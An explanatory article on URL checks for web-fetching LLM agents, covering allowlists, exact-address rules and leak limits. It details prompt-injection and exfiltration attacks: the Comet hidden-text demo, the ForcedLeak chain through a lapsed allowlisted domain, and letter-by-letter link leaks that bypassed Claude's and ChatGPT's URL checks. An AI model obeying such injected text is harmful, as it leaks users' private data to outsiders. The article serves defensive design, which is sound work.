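# Allowlists and URL checks for LLM agents: approved sites, certificates, domain age and look-alike names

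## What happens when an agent fetches a web address

A pre-fetch check is a test that software runs on a web address (URL) before an AI agent requests it. These agents are programs built around a large language model (LLM) that can open pages, follow links and sometimes fill in forms for a user. Their developers can choose among several checks, all of which start from the URL: a list of approved sites (an allowlist), a rule on the exact address, validation of the site's certificate, the age of its domain, and a search for names that imitate better-known ones. The checks are needed because a stranger's text may have influenced the model when it wrote the URL.

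### One fetch from start to finish

The model has no network connection of its own. It starts a fetch by writing a tool call, a structured block of text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. According to *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for a tool that developers can give to Claude models, the call consists of the tool's name and a URL.

Ordinary software takes over at that point. The tool takes the host, the part of the URL that names the machine to contact, and looks it up in the Domain Name System (DNS). The DNS is a distributed directory that turns names into numeric IP addresses. The tool then opens a connection to the IP address. If the URL starts with https, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given host name, and the two machines set up encryption. The tool then sends the request. The server may answer with a page,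 an error or a redirect, which is a reply that sends the client to another address. If the redirect leads to a new host, the sequence starts again from the DNS lookup.

The model receives the result as text. Anthropic's tool returns a block that contains the URL, the page's content and the time of retrieval. This block joins the user's request and the developer's instructions in the model's context, the text from which it produces its next output. Anthropic estimates that an average web page of 10 kB takes up about 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

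Some agents operate a full browser instead. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent observes the page, decides on a next step, carries out an action such as a click, and receives the new state, until the task is complete. The browser also makes requests that the model didn't specify, because most pages include images and scripts that load automatically. A check that covers only the addresses in the model's tool calls will miss these requests.

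### The parts of a URL

The generic syntax for web addresses comes from the IETF (2005), the standards body for internet protocols. Browsers work to a later standard, WHATWG's *URL*, which sets out the parsing step by step. Take this address as a sample:

`https://reader@docs.example.com:8443/guides/setup?lang=en`

| Part | In the sample | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Selects the protocol |
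| User information | `reader` | An optional login name, which ends at the @ sign |
| Host | `docs.example.com` | Names the machine to contact |
| Port | `8443` | Selects a service on that machine (the default for https is 443) |
| Path | `/guides/setup` | Identifies a resource on the host |
| Query | `lang=en` | Carries further data, after the question mark |

The registrable domain in the sample is `example.com`, the part that someone registered and controls. Its owner can create `docs.example.com`, or any other name ending in `.example.com`, without asking anyone.

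Software relies on Mozilla's *Public Suffix List*, rather than counting dots, to find the registrable domain. The list records the endings, such as com and co.uk, under which people can register names directly, and the registrable domain is the ending plus one more label to its left. According to Mozilla's *Learn more about the Public Suffix List*, the list exists because early browsers used a simple rule about dots that let a website set a cookie for the whole of co.uk, which browsers then sent to every site registered there. The list also includes some hosting services. Because `github.io` is on it, `whatwg.github.io` counts as a registrable domain, and other sites under `github.io` may belong to unrelated people. WHATWG cautions that the list can't serve as a hard security boundary because copies of it differ between programs.

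Names with non-ASCII letters must also be converted to ASCII. *Punycode* (Costello, 2003) defines a reversible way to do this, and the DNS stores the result with the prefix `xn--`. For example, `faß.example` becomes `xn--fa-hia.example`.

User information comes before the host in a web address, which can mislead a hasty reader. In a 2005 example from the IETF, an address appears to belong to `cnn.example.com`, but its actual host is 10.0.0.1, which comes after the @ sign. The example concerns human readers, but an allowlist check that looks for a familiar name near the start of the string would misidentify the host in the same way.

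### Four harms

Developers may want a pre-fetch check to prevent any of four harms. These harms have different causes, so a defence against one may have no effect on another.

A page that an agent fetches can contain prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, contrasts it with older attacks such as SQL injection, which target parsers with a strict syntax. A model has no comparable syntax to enforce, and it cannot reliably tell a user's command from a sentence on a page that resembles one. Vardanyan cites a demonstration by the security team at Brave, a browser company, against Perplexity's AI browser Comet. The team hid instructions on a page in white text on a white background and in HTML comments. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Comet carried out actions on other sites, including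 fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. An address check protects against this only by keeping the agent away from a page, and that protection is limited because the changing content of a trusted site can also carry injected text.

An agent can also leak private data through the address it requests, which security engineers call exfiltration. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the simplest case. Injected text leads the model to request a URL on an attacker's server with, for instance, the user's email address in the query, and the attacker reads it in the server's log. HTTPS doesn't prevent this, because it hides the path and query from others along the route but not from the server that receives them. The model's visible answer may contain nothing sensitive, and the request may happen in the background to load an embedded image.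 Honest sites can also end up with the data. Anthropic has told developers that publishers may retain any parameters in a URL that Claude fetches from them.

Sending the request leaks any private data in the address, so inspecting the returned page can't prevent the leak. Data in the host name can leak even earlier, because the DNS lookup normally passes the name to a server that the domain's owner runs.

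An agent can also leak data through a series of requests, without any single address containing it. In July 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found such a leak in Claude's fetch tool. Paul built a site that generated a series of links for the agent to choose from, and the agent's choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic told Paul that it had already identified the problem internally. It fixed the problem by stopping the tool from following links found in pages it had fetched.

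The computer that runs the tool can often reach internal addresses that an outsider can't, such as an administration page on an office network or a service that accepts connections only from the same machine. Making a server fetch such an address on an outsider's behalf is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The port matters as well as the host. The IETF describes URLs that point to another service's port, so that a seemingly harmless retrieval makes that service act. Its usual example is port 25, which an outsider can use to make a client send email unwittingly. It advises applications to refuse ports from 0 to 1023 unless the protocol in use is compatible with the one expected there.

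The remaining harm, credentials typed into a false site, mostly concerns agents that operate a browser, because a tool that only retrieves text can't fill in forms. Mudryi and colleagues note that browsing agents routinely handle passwords, session tokens (which keep a user logged in) and API keys. Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, tries to keep these secrets from the model by putting only a placeholder in the prompt. The agent's software substitutes the real value just before it acts. This limits what the model's provider can see, but it doesn't ensure that the secret goes to the right site. The wrong secret may also be entered, according to Mudryi and colleagues, because a model's output varies from run to run. They also found a way around Browser Use's domain check and a way to steal credentials, which they backed with a working exploit.

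No single check addresses all four harms. An attacker can hold a valid certificate for a site built to collect stolen data. A test for internal IP addresses doesn't block any public phishing pages. OpenAI's safeguard allows automatic loading only of addresses that an independent web crawler has already seen in public, and the company claims only that this protects against leaks through the URL. The page at a permitted address may still contain harmful instructions. Allowlists protect against more than most checks do, but an approved site can redirect the agent elsewhere or display text written by a stranger.

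### Where a check can run

A developer can place a check in the model's instructions, in the code of the fetching tool, in an egress proxy (a gateway that all outgoing requests must pass through and that can refuse them), or on the model provider's servers.

The model receives a rule in its instructions, such as "visit only example.com", as text, just as it receives the contents of a hostile page, and its next output depends on both. The model may follow the rule nearly every time, but when it doesn't, nothing stops the request. Vardanyan argues that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable once an agent has access to a bank account or an inbox. The figure is illustrative, and he draws on experience running a commercial browser agent rather than on a controlled test. His argument doesn't depend much on the exact number, since an outsider can keep trying new wordings with little effort.

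Checks in tool code, in a proxy or on a provider's servers are enforcement, because the decision falls to software that doesn't take instructions from the page. They differ in what they can see and in what they cover:

- Tool code has the full URL before anything leaves the machine, so it can test the path and query as well as the host. It governs only its own tool. If the agent can also run shell commands, a request made from there goes around the check.
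- An egress proxy covers every program behind it, provided the network has no other way out. On an HTTPS connection it normally sees the host and port but not the path or query, unless its operator has set it up to decrypt traffic. A proxy that doesn't decrypt can refuse an unknown site and will not notice an email address in a query sent to an approved one.
- A provider can apply rules where the request originates. Anthropic's fetch tool runs on the company's side: a developer supplies a list of allowed or blocked domains, and a URL that breaks the rules produces an error in place of a page. The request never crosses the customer's own network, so the customer's proxy has no chance to inspect it.

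Anthropic's tool has a built-in rule, which the developer doesn't have to configure, that refuses any URL that has not already appeared in the conversation, as well as URLs from its code-execution and shell tools. This blocks the simplest form of exfiltration, in which the model builds a URL out of private data. When the tool first came out, Willison (2025) had hoped that the software around the model would allow only URLs from the user's own messages, and he was disappointed that the rule also allowed URLs from earlier tool results. Ten months later, Paul's leak went through links in fetched pages, which the rule was too permissive to block.

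Enforcement is also weaker than it looks when a language model makes the decision. Some developers add a classifier that scans incoming content for signs of attack. Vardanyan objects that the classifier reads the same untrusted page, so an attacker can write text that it will classify as safe or that exploits it directly. He accepts that a classifier makes attacks harder, but does not regard it as a security boundary.

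### What a person at a browser has

People also open hostile addresses, and browsers have added protections over the years. They show a full-page warning when a certificate fails validation or the address is on a list of known phishing pages. A password manager offers a saved password only on the domain where the user saved it, so a convincing imitation gets no password from it even if the user notices nothing. Browsers also keep the address in view. WHATWG expects users to make trust decisions from the address bar, so it tells browser makers to remove URL components that could help with spoofing from the address they display.

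A plain fetch tool has none of these protections unless its developer builds them. The address is just another line of text in the model's context, a failed connection returns an error code, and the user may see only the finished answer after many fetches. Agents that drive a real browser keep some of the protections, but the model, rather than the user, often has to respond to the warning.

People don't always check carefully, however. Vardanyan describes users who face so many permission requests that they approve them out of habit, and OpenAI gives much the same reason for not warning about every unfamiliar site. Still, when OpenAI's software can't confirm that an address is already public, it either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation and lets them decide whether to open it. The password manager is probably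 a better example for agent designers, since it compares domains in code and doesn't rely on the user's attention.

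## Lists of approved sites

When an agent with an allowlist requests a page, software compares the address with the approved entries and sends the request only if one of them matches. A blocklist contains forbidden sites instead, and requests to all others go through. An outsider can register a new domain for a few dollars, and the agent can reach it until someone adds it to the blocklist. An allowlist blocks the new domain from the start, but it also blocks every harmless site that the developer forgot to include.

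### Matching an address against the list

The software first parses the URL and extracts the host. Under exact matching, an entry covers only that host, so `example.com` does not cover `docs.example.com`. Under subdomain matching, an entry covers the host itself and every name that ends in a dot followed by the entry. Without the dot, `example.com` would also match `notexample.com`, which anyone could have registered. Some products use a wildcard, `*.example.com`, to cover subdomains explicitly. Conventions vary on whether the wildcard also covers the bare `example.com`, so developers should check how their product handles it.

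An entry can also include a path, so that `example.com/blog` approves only part of a site. The check needs to match the whole path segment, because a simple test for paths that begin with `/blog` would also accept `/blogger`.

A developer can also limit the request method, the part of a web request that specifies what the server should do. GET retrieves a page, HEAD retrieves only its headers, and OPTIONS requests a list of the methods the server supports. POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE usually send data to the server or change something on it.

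Suppose a developer approves two entries, `example.com` and `example.org/guides`, and permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. Each entry covers subdomains, and the path entry covers everything beneath it. Six requests then fare as follows:

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GET `https://docs.example.com/setup` | Allowed | The host is a subdomain of `example.com` |
| GET `https://notexample.com/setup` | Refused | No dot comes before `example.com`, so this is a different domain |
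| GET `https://example.com.other.example/` | Refused | The host ends in `other.example`, whose owner can put any words in front |
| GET `https://example.org/guides/install` | Allowed | The host matches and the path lies under `/guides` |
| GET `https://example.org/account` | Refused | The host matches but the path does not |
| POST `https://example.com/upload` | Refused | The host matches but the developer has not permitted POST |

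Exact matching would change the first verdict to a refusal. Adding the user's email address to that URL as a query would not change the verdict, because neither entry restricts the query.

Method limits are harder to enforce in a proxy than in tool code, because HTTPS encrypts the method along with the path. According to an early version of *network proxy*, the manual for the proxy in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the limit did not apply to HTTPS connections, which make up most web traffic. According to a later version, the proxy has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to read the method, and it blocks the connection if it can't.

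### What current products allow by default

Anthropic lets developers restrict its web fetch tool with entries such as `example.com` or `example.com/blog`, written without the `https://`. Each domain entry also covers its subdomains, so `example.com` makes a separate entry for `docs.example.com` unnecessary, though Anthropic's sample list contains both. A request can include allowed domains or blocked domains, but not both, so a developer who wants to approve `example.com` but exclude a subdomain where customers upload files has to list the wanted subdomains one by one. Without a list, the tool can fetch from any site, but only if the exact address has already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic recommends that developers worried about exfiltration use an allowlist and cap the number of fetches, which has no default limit.

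Coding agents write and run software, and they need the network mainly to download packages, the ready-made code that most programs depend on. Their makers can predict many of the sites they will need, and several products come with a prepared list. The table shows the defaults for Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and GitHub's agentic workflows, which are automated jobs that an AI agent such as Copilot or Claude carries out. The Codex defaults come from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, and the agentic workflow defaults come from GitHub's *Network Permissions*.

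| Product | Access before anyone changes a setting | What a developer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, cloud sessions | "Trusted": package registries and other listed domains | Other access levels |
| OpenAI Codex, cloud sessions | None while the agent works | An empty list, a preset list of common dependencies, or all domains |
| GitHub agentic workflows | Basic infrastructure, such as certificate services, Ubuntu, common package mirrors and Microsoft sources | Ready-made groups for Python or Node.js, and individual domains |

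OpenAI's Codex has the strictest default of these. Each cloud session starts with a setup phase, when Codex can use the network to install the packages the developer specified. The agent then works offline unless the developer has turned internet access on. Secrets such as API keys are available only during setup, so hostile text that the agent reads later cannot make it leak them.

A developer who turns access on can add domains to the empty list or to the preset, and can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The preset contains more than 70 package registries, content delivery networks and other hosts, according to Vaughan's *Securing Codex CLI* (2026). At this point OpenAI also displays a warning, which Willison reproduces, about prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, malware, and content with licence restrictions. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, offers similar choices. Kiro's *Internet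 Access* lists a minimum level for its connections, a level for common dependencies, the open internet, and a custom list.

The Codex proxy blocks everything if the allowlist is empty. Denied domains override allowed ones, so a developer can approve a site but block one of its subdomains, which Anthropic's fetch tool doesn't permit. Unless the developer has allowed local addresses, the proxy also blocks an approved host name that resolves to a private address.

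These settings don't cover every session. Claude Code's "Trusted" list, for instance, applies to sessions in Anthropic's cloud. The same web and mobile apps can also use a feature called Remote Control to connect to a session on the user's own computer, and that session uses the computer's own network.

### The dispute over strict lists

Vardanyan argues for short, strict lists. He believes an agent that can browse anywhere has an unbounded attack surface, so developers should restrict each agent to the sites its job requires. If the job is to copy records from a customer database into Salesforce, the network should allow only those two sites. Injected text may still reach the agent, but the agent can't visit the attacker's server or send anything to it.

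Vardanyan therefore recommends several narrow agents instead of one general one. A read-only assistant can summarise a page but has no tools for clicking or opening tabs. A data-entry agent fills in particular forms and often cannot leave the site. A research agent can browse a fixed set of sites, such as LinkedIn and public news pages.

The research agent needs more than a list because strangers write most of what appears on LinkedIn and can read what the agent posts there. Vardanyan therefore adds a rule in code that stops the agent from using page elements with labels such as "send", "post" or "delete". He bases his argument on the design and reports no experiment that compares attacks on agents with and without a strict list.

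OpenAI gave two reasons in January 2026 for not relying on lists of trusted sites in ChatGPT. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so an attacker can sometimes use a link on an approved domain to send the agent to their own server. Rigid lists also cause frequent warnings and false alarms, because people visit far more than a handful of popular sites, and this can train them to click through warnings without thinking.

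The point about redirects applies to software that checks only the first address. Software that checks every address in the chain against the same list will refuse the attacker's server when the redirect arrives. The point about warnings is harder to answer because it depends on what happens after a refusal. *Network & Proxy*, an unofficial copy of the settings reference for Claude Code, describes an option for company administrators that blocks unlisted domains without asking the user. This keeps users from getting into the habit of clicking through warnings, but some legitimate tasks will fail.

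In its guide to Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic also warns that users who must approve every shell command pay less attention to each one. But it recommends a different solution, which includes a list of network hosts fixed in advance.

The two companies have different agents in mind. A coding agent on one project uses a fairly stable set of hosts, and OpenAI itself supplies a list for Codex, whereas a ChatGPT user may ask about anything. Most of the disagreement seems to come down to whether somebody can list the agent's sites before it starts work. The remaining question is how often a strict list stops a legitimate task, which neither Vardanyan nor OpenAI reports.

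### Ways out through an approved site

Even a short list prevents leaks only if no approved site offers a way to pass data on. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, thinks developers could build safely on Anthropic's allowlist if they approved only domains that "absolutely cannot be used for exfiltrating data", but he says this is tricky.

To keep outsiders from collecting an agent's data, an approved site must have no place where the agent can leave data that an outsider can pick up. This is a much stricter condition than trusting the site's owner, because an outsider can use such a place even if the owner is honest.

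On sites where anyone can post, such as forums and public code hosts, an outsider can read comments the agent writes and post comments for the agent to read. Limiting the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests usually prevents it from commenting, because posting normally takes a POST request, but the agent can still read the outsider's comments.

Shared hosting and storage services keep many customers' material under one domain. If a developer wants one project's site on `github.io` but lists the whole domain in Anthropic's fetch tool, every other user's site there is approved too, because the tool includes subdomains. Listing only the project's subdomain, such as `whatwg.github.io`, avoids this. Software could catch many such mistakes by rejecting any entry that appears on Mozilla's Public Suffix List. That check would miss services that separate customers by path, where the developer needs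 to restrict the path as well. Some storage services also give customers a log of requests for their files. An outsider with an account on such a service can read any private data that an agent includes in the addresses it requests, so restricting the agent to GET requests does not prevent the leak.

Package registries and APIs are a problem for allowlists because they accept uploads. Vaughan's sample list for Codex includes OpenAI's API and wildcards for two package registries, for GitHub and for the domain that serves GitHub users' files. A coding agent could plausibly need all of these, but anyone can publish malicious packages on the registries or malicious files on GitHub. If an approved API accepts files, an attacker can also inject text containing the key to the attacker's own account and an instruction to upload files there.

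A proxy can close that opening if it attaches the developer's credentials to each request and rejects any others. Claude Code's cloud sessions do something close to this for git, the program most developers use to store and share versions of their code. According to personal notes by dsebastien, git traffic goes through a dedicated proxy that manages the login with limited-scope credentials. The same notes list the domains approved by default, which include code hosts, container registries and cloud platforms, all of which let customers store their own material.

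Wildcards widen all of these gaps. `*.example.com` may cover a company's documentation, its customer forum, its file store and any subdomain it creates next year. It may also cover a forgotten subdomain that still points to a cloud service the company no longer pays for. A stranger may be able to claim that service and take over the subdomain. Vaughan notes that Codex even accepts a wildcard for an entire top-level domain, which would approve any site an attacker registered under it. Full host names take more effort to maintain, but a developer can review them one at a time and check for look-alike letters.

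### Lapsed domains and the ForcedLeak case

An entry can become dangerous even if the list doesn't change. If a domain's owner doesn't renew the registration, anyone can eventually buy the name, and the software will treat the buyer's server as approved.

Noma Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, found a case of this in Agentforce, the platform on which Salesforce's customers build their agents. It named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The flaw affected customers who also used Web-to-Lead, a feature that puts a form on a public web page and stores the answers as sales leads. The Hacker News (2025) gives the sequence in five steps:

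1. An outsider fills in the form and puts instructions for an AI agent in the description field.
2. An employee asks Agentforce to process the new lead.
3. The agent carries out the employee's request and the hidden instructions together.
4. It retrieves details of other sales leads from the customer database.
5. The details leave in a request for an image on a domain that the outsider controls.

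Salesforce had an allowlist to guard against the last step. It used a Content Security Policy, a set of website rules that limits where the user's browser may load images and other resources from. Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that the policy still contained a wildcard for a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain, and the lead data arrived in their server's logs. The Hacker News reports that the domain cost as little as $5.

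The data travelled in the image's URL, in an ordinary GET request, so a limit on request methods would have made no difference. Noma's attack was a demonstration, and SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* presents it as something criminals could have carried out. Noma has a commercial interest in such findings, but Salesforce recovered the domain and changed its product, which supports the main facts.

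Salesforce also audited and corrected its policy, then added Trusted URLs, which stops its agents from producing links to untrusted domains, according to Willison. Salesforce deployed it on 8 September, and the flaw became public on 25 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*.

Trusted URLs is itself an allowlist. It improves on the check in the user's browser because it acts on the agent's output and covers links as well as images. It would still fail if another trusted domain lapsed. Noma seems to recognise this, because in a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben it describes the new controls as a way to make sure that Salesforce maintains its trusted domains properly.

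Vardanyan published his argument for strict lists about two months after the ForcedLeak disclosure, and Salesforce was one of the two sites in his example. A list of two live, well-chosen hosts would have stopped the ForcedLeak request, but the case shows that someone has to maintain the entries. A developer can record who owns each domain and when its registration ends, and remove the entry before the owner gives up the name. A registration date later than the date of the entry is a sign that the domain has a new owner.

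### Injected text on ordinary websites

An allowlist can also reduce the amount of hostile text an agent reads if approved sites contain less of it than the rest of the web. The best available evidence comes from Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as commands to ignore previous instructions. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. Two reviewers then separated real injections from tutorials and news articles that only quoted such phrases.

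The search found 12,075 confirmed injections on 285 hosts, or about one host in 87,000. Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections. 17.6% were in material that third parties supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in users' comments and similar contributions.

The proportions are different when counted by host, which is more useful for someone choosing entries for a list. Third parties or users, rather than the operator, were the source of the text on 106 of the 285 affected hosts (37%). On those hosts, a developer could have learned little about the text from the operator's good reputation.

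Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates among the 10,000 highest-ranked domains, whatever their topic, and a sharp rise beyond rank 100,000. A list of well-known sites should therefore keep out some injected text. But job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services had elevated rates even among some of the higher-ranked domains, while banking and air travel had comparatively low rates. The study did not examine any developer's actual allowlist, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often an agent using one would encounter injections.

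Cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the researchers' total to 15,387 injections. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or an agent's instructions. Commands to produce garbage (8,469) and demands that AI systems not reuse personal or copyrighted material (4,093) were far more common. Some of the injections come from operators of legitimate sites who don't want automated visitors, so the owner of a site that a developer has approved may still object to the agent.

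The researchers also tested whether the injections work by giving 13 models the pages containing 100 of them, in four formats, and asking for summaries. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text and in 1.1% of runs on HTML, where the markup can reveal that a passage is hidden from human readers. Small models complied most often, at 8% on plain text. Closed-source models, including GPT, complied in 0.6% of runs across all formats. The experiment covered only summaries, so it doesn't establish what an agent with tools would have done.

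Many injections stay in place for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. A developer who searches a site for known injection phrases before approving it would therefore have a fair chance of finding an existing injection, but would miss any that visitors post later.

Khodayari and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound. Their search would miss injections in other languages or disguised wording, and text that sites show only to AI agents. It also covers little of what lies behind a login, which is a considerable gap because company agents do much of their work there. In the ForcedLeak demonstration, for example, the hostile text was in a sales lead inside a customer database, where no public web crawler could have read it.

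## Approving the exact address instead of the site

An allowlist entry covers every address on a site, including one that the model has built from private data. Another kind of pre-fetch check ignores the site's reputation and tests whether the exact address could contain the user's data. If the address existed before the conversation began, the model can't have built it from something the user said.

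OpenAI and Anthropic both check that an address is old, OpenAI by comparing it with a record of the public web and Anthropic by comparing it with earlier text in the conversation.

### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI described its method for ChatGPT in January 2026. It has four steps:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web much as a search engine does, visits public pages and records their addresses. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
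2. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, software compares the full URL with the crawler's record.
3. If the URL matches, the agent loads it without asking the user.
4. If it doesn't match, the software tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user.

Suppose the crawler has recorded `https://example.com/weather`, and an attacker injects an instruction for the model to add the user's postcode to that address as a query. The crawler hasn't recorded the longer address, so it doesn't load automatically, whether `example.com` belongs to a national weather service or to the attacker.

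The crawler has to be independent of user conversations. If the index also included addresses from conversations, one of them could contain a user's data, and the check would then accept it. Even with an independent crawler, OpenAI says only that a public address is much less likely to contain private data. For example, someone may have posted the secret link to a private document on a forum, though that link would already have leaked.

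OpenAI also published a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. The security researcher Johann Rehberger discusses it in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* and adds that, as far as he understands, ChatGPT also treats a URL the user typed as safe for the rest of the chat.

Rehberger had reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check that December without explaining how it decided which URLs were safe. Rehberger later found ways around the check and discovered that parts of the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it. He still sees a risk that an OpenAI developer who doesn't know about the check could build a feature without it.

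OpenAI claims only that the method prevents an agent from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself. It does not promise that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, or that browsing is safe in general.

The guarantee also covers only data sent "quietly", because a user who clicks through the warning can still send the data. OpenAI worries that frequent warnings about unlisted sites would teach people to ignore them, and the same could happen here if many harmless addresses are missing from the index. New pages, pages behind a login and a site's own search results pages are likely to be missing. Neither OpenAI's post nor Rehberger's article reports how often the check interrupts a legitimate fetch or how many attacks it stops.

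*The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of attacks that make agents leak secrets, provides indirect evidence. A model accessed through the developer API leaked in up to 100% of trials, while ChatGPT leaked in none of 48 valid trials. The researchers couldn't see inside ChatGPT, so the study does not attribute this difference to any particular safeguard. The study also shows that written instructions are fragile. A confidentiality instruction that forbade disclosure "in any form" reduced leaks from 31.9% to zero, but leaks rose to 48.8% with a version that named specific behaviours and omitted that phrase.

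### Anthropic's rule on where an address came from

Anthropic's web fetch tool can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. According to Anthropic, the address can come from a user's message, the result of a tool that the developer's own software runs, or an earlier web search or fetch. If the user names an article without giving its address, Claude can look for it with the web search tool, if the developer has turned that on, and then fetch an address from the results.

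This rule blocks the weather example too, because the address with the postcode does not appear in the conversation. Willison tried something similar in the consumer Claude app in September 2025, and the tool would not open an address that Claude had constructed. He presumed the tool requires an exact match.

Unlike a check against a public index, the rule works when a user pastes a link to a new or unlisted page, since no crawler needs to have seen it. But an address also becomes acceptable if an outsider gets it into the conversation. Willison points out that a "user message" in the API may contain much more than the user's own words, because many applications insert emails or documents into the same block of text. Results from the developer's tools can also contain untrusted text.

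Anthropic's newer documentation describes a setting that refuses addresses found only in the results of the developer's tools. Developers who use it still have to keep untrusted documents out of user messages. The company also warns that some risk remains and recommends using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

### Leaks through ready-made links

Ayush Paul's leak exploited a further weakness in the consumer version of Claude. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the fetch tool also accepted links inside pages it had already fetched. The owner of a fetched page could therefore add addresses to the permitted list by linking to them. White Cloud Security's *The AI Is Now an Attack Surface* (2026) dates Paul's article to 9 July 2026.

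Paul's site showed its hostile page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to spot. The page claimed that an AI assistant had to identify its user, and it offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. Each link led to a page with more links, so Claude could spell out a name by following them, and the site's log recorded the links it followed. Claude had not written any of the addresses itself, and every request passed the check.

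According to White Cloud Security's summary, Claude had no record of Paul's home city and worked it out from the name of a hackathon he had started at school. A filter that searches outgoing requests for stored secrets might have caught his name, because the later addresses spelled it out in full, but the filter would have had no entry for the city.

Anthropic's fix stops the tool from following links in fetched pages, so Claude can't go from a contents page to a chapter unless the user supplies the chapter's address or a search finds it. White Cloud Security notes that Paul's research concerned the everyday Claude assistant, not Claude Code. Developers who use the API should test the behaviour, because Anthropic's documentation from earlier in 2026 lists previous fetch results as a permitted source of addresses.

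ChatGPT had a similar leak earlier. *ZombieAgent*, published by the security company Radware in January 2026, describes an attack on a rule that stopped ChatGPT from altering the URLs it received. The attacker sent the user an email containing a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it read the email and opened the addresses in an order that spelled out private data. SecurityWeek wrote that the protection was ineffective because the agent never modified a URL.

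Radware, which is developing a product to protect agents, reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to a press report, *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user provided it in the chat.

This makes the attack harder, but the attacker's addresses can be in the index too. Embrace The Red notes that anyone with a fairly large website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough for one per letter and digit. The pages can be ordinary, since the attacker only has to tell the model which page stands for which character. OpenAI acknowledges this leak in its paper.

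### How much the choice of address can reveal

The size of the leak depends on how many addresses the outsider can offer and how many the agent opens. Suppose the outsider controls N addresses that the check accepts, and can see each request for them. One fetch has N possible outcomes, so k fetches have N^k. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, so k fetches can leak at most log₂(N^k) = k × log₂ N bits.

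With 36 addresses, each fetch can leak up to about 5.2 bits, so a cap of five fetches limits the leak to about 26 bits. The table gives the limit for other cases.

| Addresses the outsider controls | 1 fetch | 5 fetches | 20 fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 5 bits | 20 bits |
| 36 | 5.2 bits | 26 bits | 103 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 50 bits | 199 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20 bits | 100 bits | 399 bits |

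Extra addresses help the outsider fairly little. Increasing them from 1,000 to a million only doubles the leak, as does doubling the number of fetches the agent can make. Developers therefore gain more from limiting fetches than from trying to keep the outsider's pages out of an index.

According to Anthropic's newer documentation, the limit in its tool applies to each turn of the conversation separately. A cap of five fetches could let through 26 bits per turn, or about 260 bits over ten turns. Failed fetches also count towards the cap, as they should, because the outsider's server can log a request even if it answers with an error.

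Twenty-six bits can distinguish about 60 million possibilities. Leaking that much may be harmless or serious, depending on the secret. With 36 addresses, a random 128-bit key would take at least 25 fetches to leak. A six-digit login code has only a million possible values, so four fetches could reveal it. Two addresses and one fetch are enough to tell an outsider whether the user has a particular illness.

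These figures are upper limits on what the choices alone can reveal. A real attack will often reveal less, because the model has to follow the outsider's code without mistakes and requests may arrive out of order. The formula leaves out the timing of the requests, which could reveal a little more.

Rehberger suggests two ways to make the attack harder. The agent's software could block a second visit to the same full URL in a session, or keep a copy of each page for a few minutes so that a repeat visit sends no new request. Either would disrupt a simple letter-by-letter scheme, because many names repeat a letter.

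Neither remedy lowers the theoretical limit by much. Five different addresses chosen in order from 36 still allow about 45 million sequences, or 25.4 bits. An outsider can also prepare separate addresses for each position in the message, as Radware did to preserve character order, so the agent never needs to repeat a visit.

A stronger remedy is to give the agent only copies of pages that the provider saved earlier. No request reaches the outsider's server during the conversation, so the server can't record which page the agent chose. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode restricts browsing in this way, according to the website Anti-Abuse. The mode also stops ChatGPT from fetching web images and turns off several other features, and OpenAI cautions that it isn't meant for everyone. Anthropic's fetch tool also keeps copies of pages, but it does so for speed and Anthropic says the behaviour may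 change, so developers can't count on it to prevent leaks.

### Rules tied to the user's task

An address can be public and contain no private data, yet be unrelated to the user's request. An agent asked to download a company's annual report could instead download a malicious file from a page that any crawler can find. To prevent this, software has to compare the address with the task.

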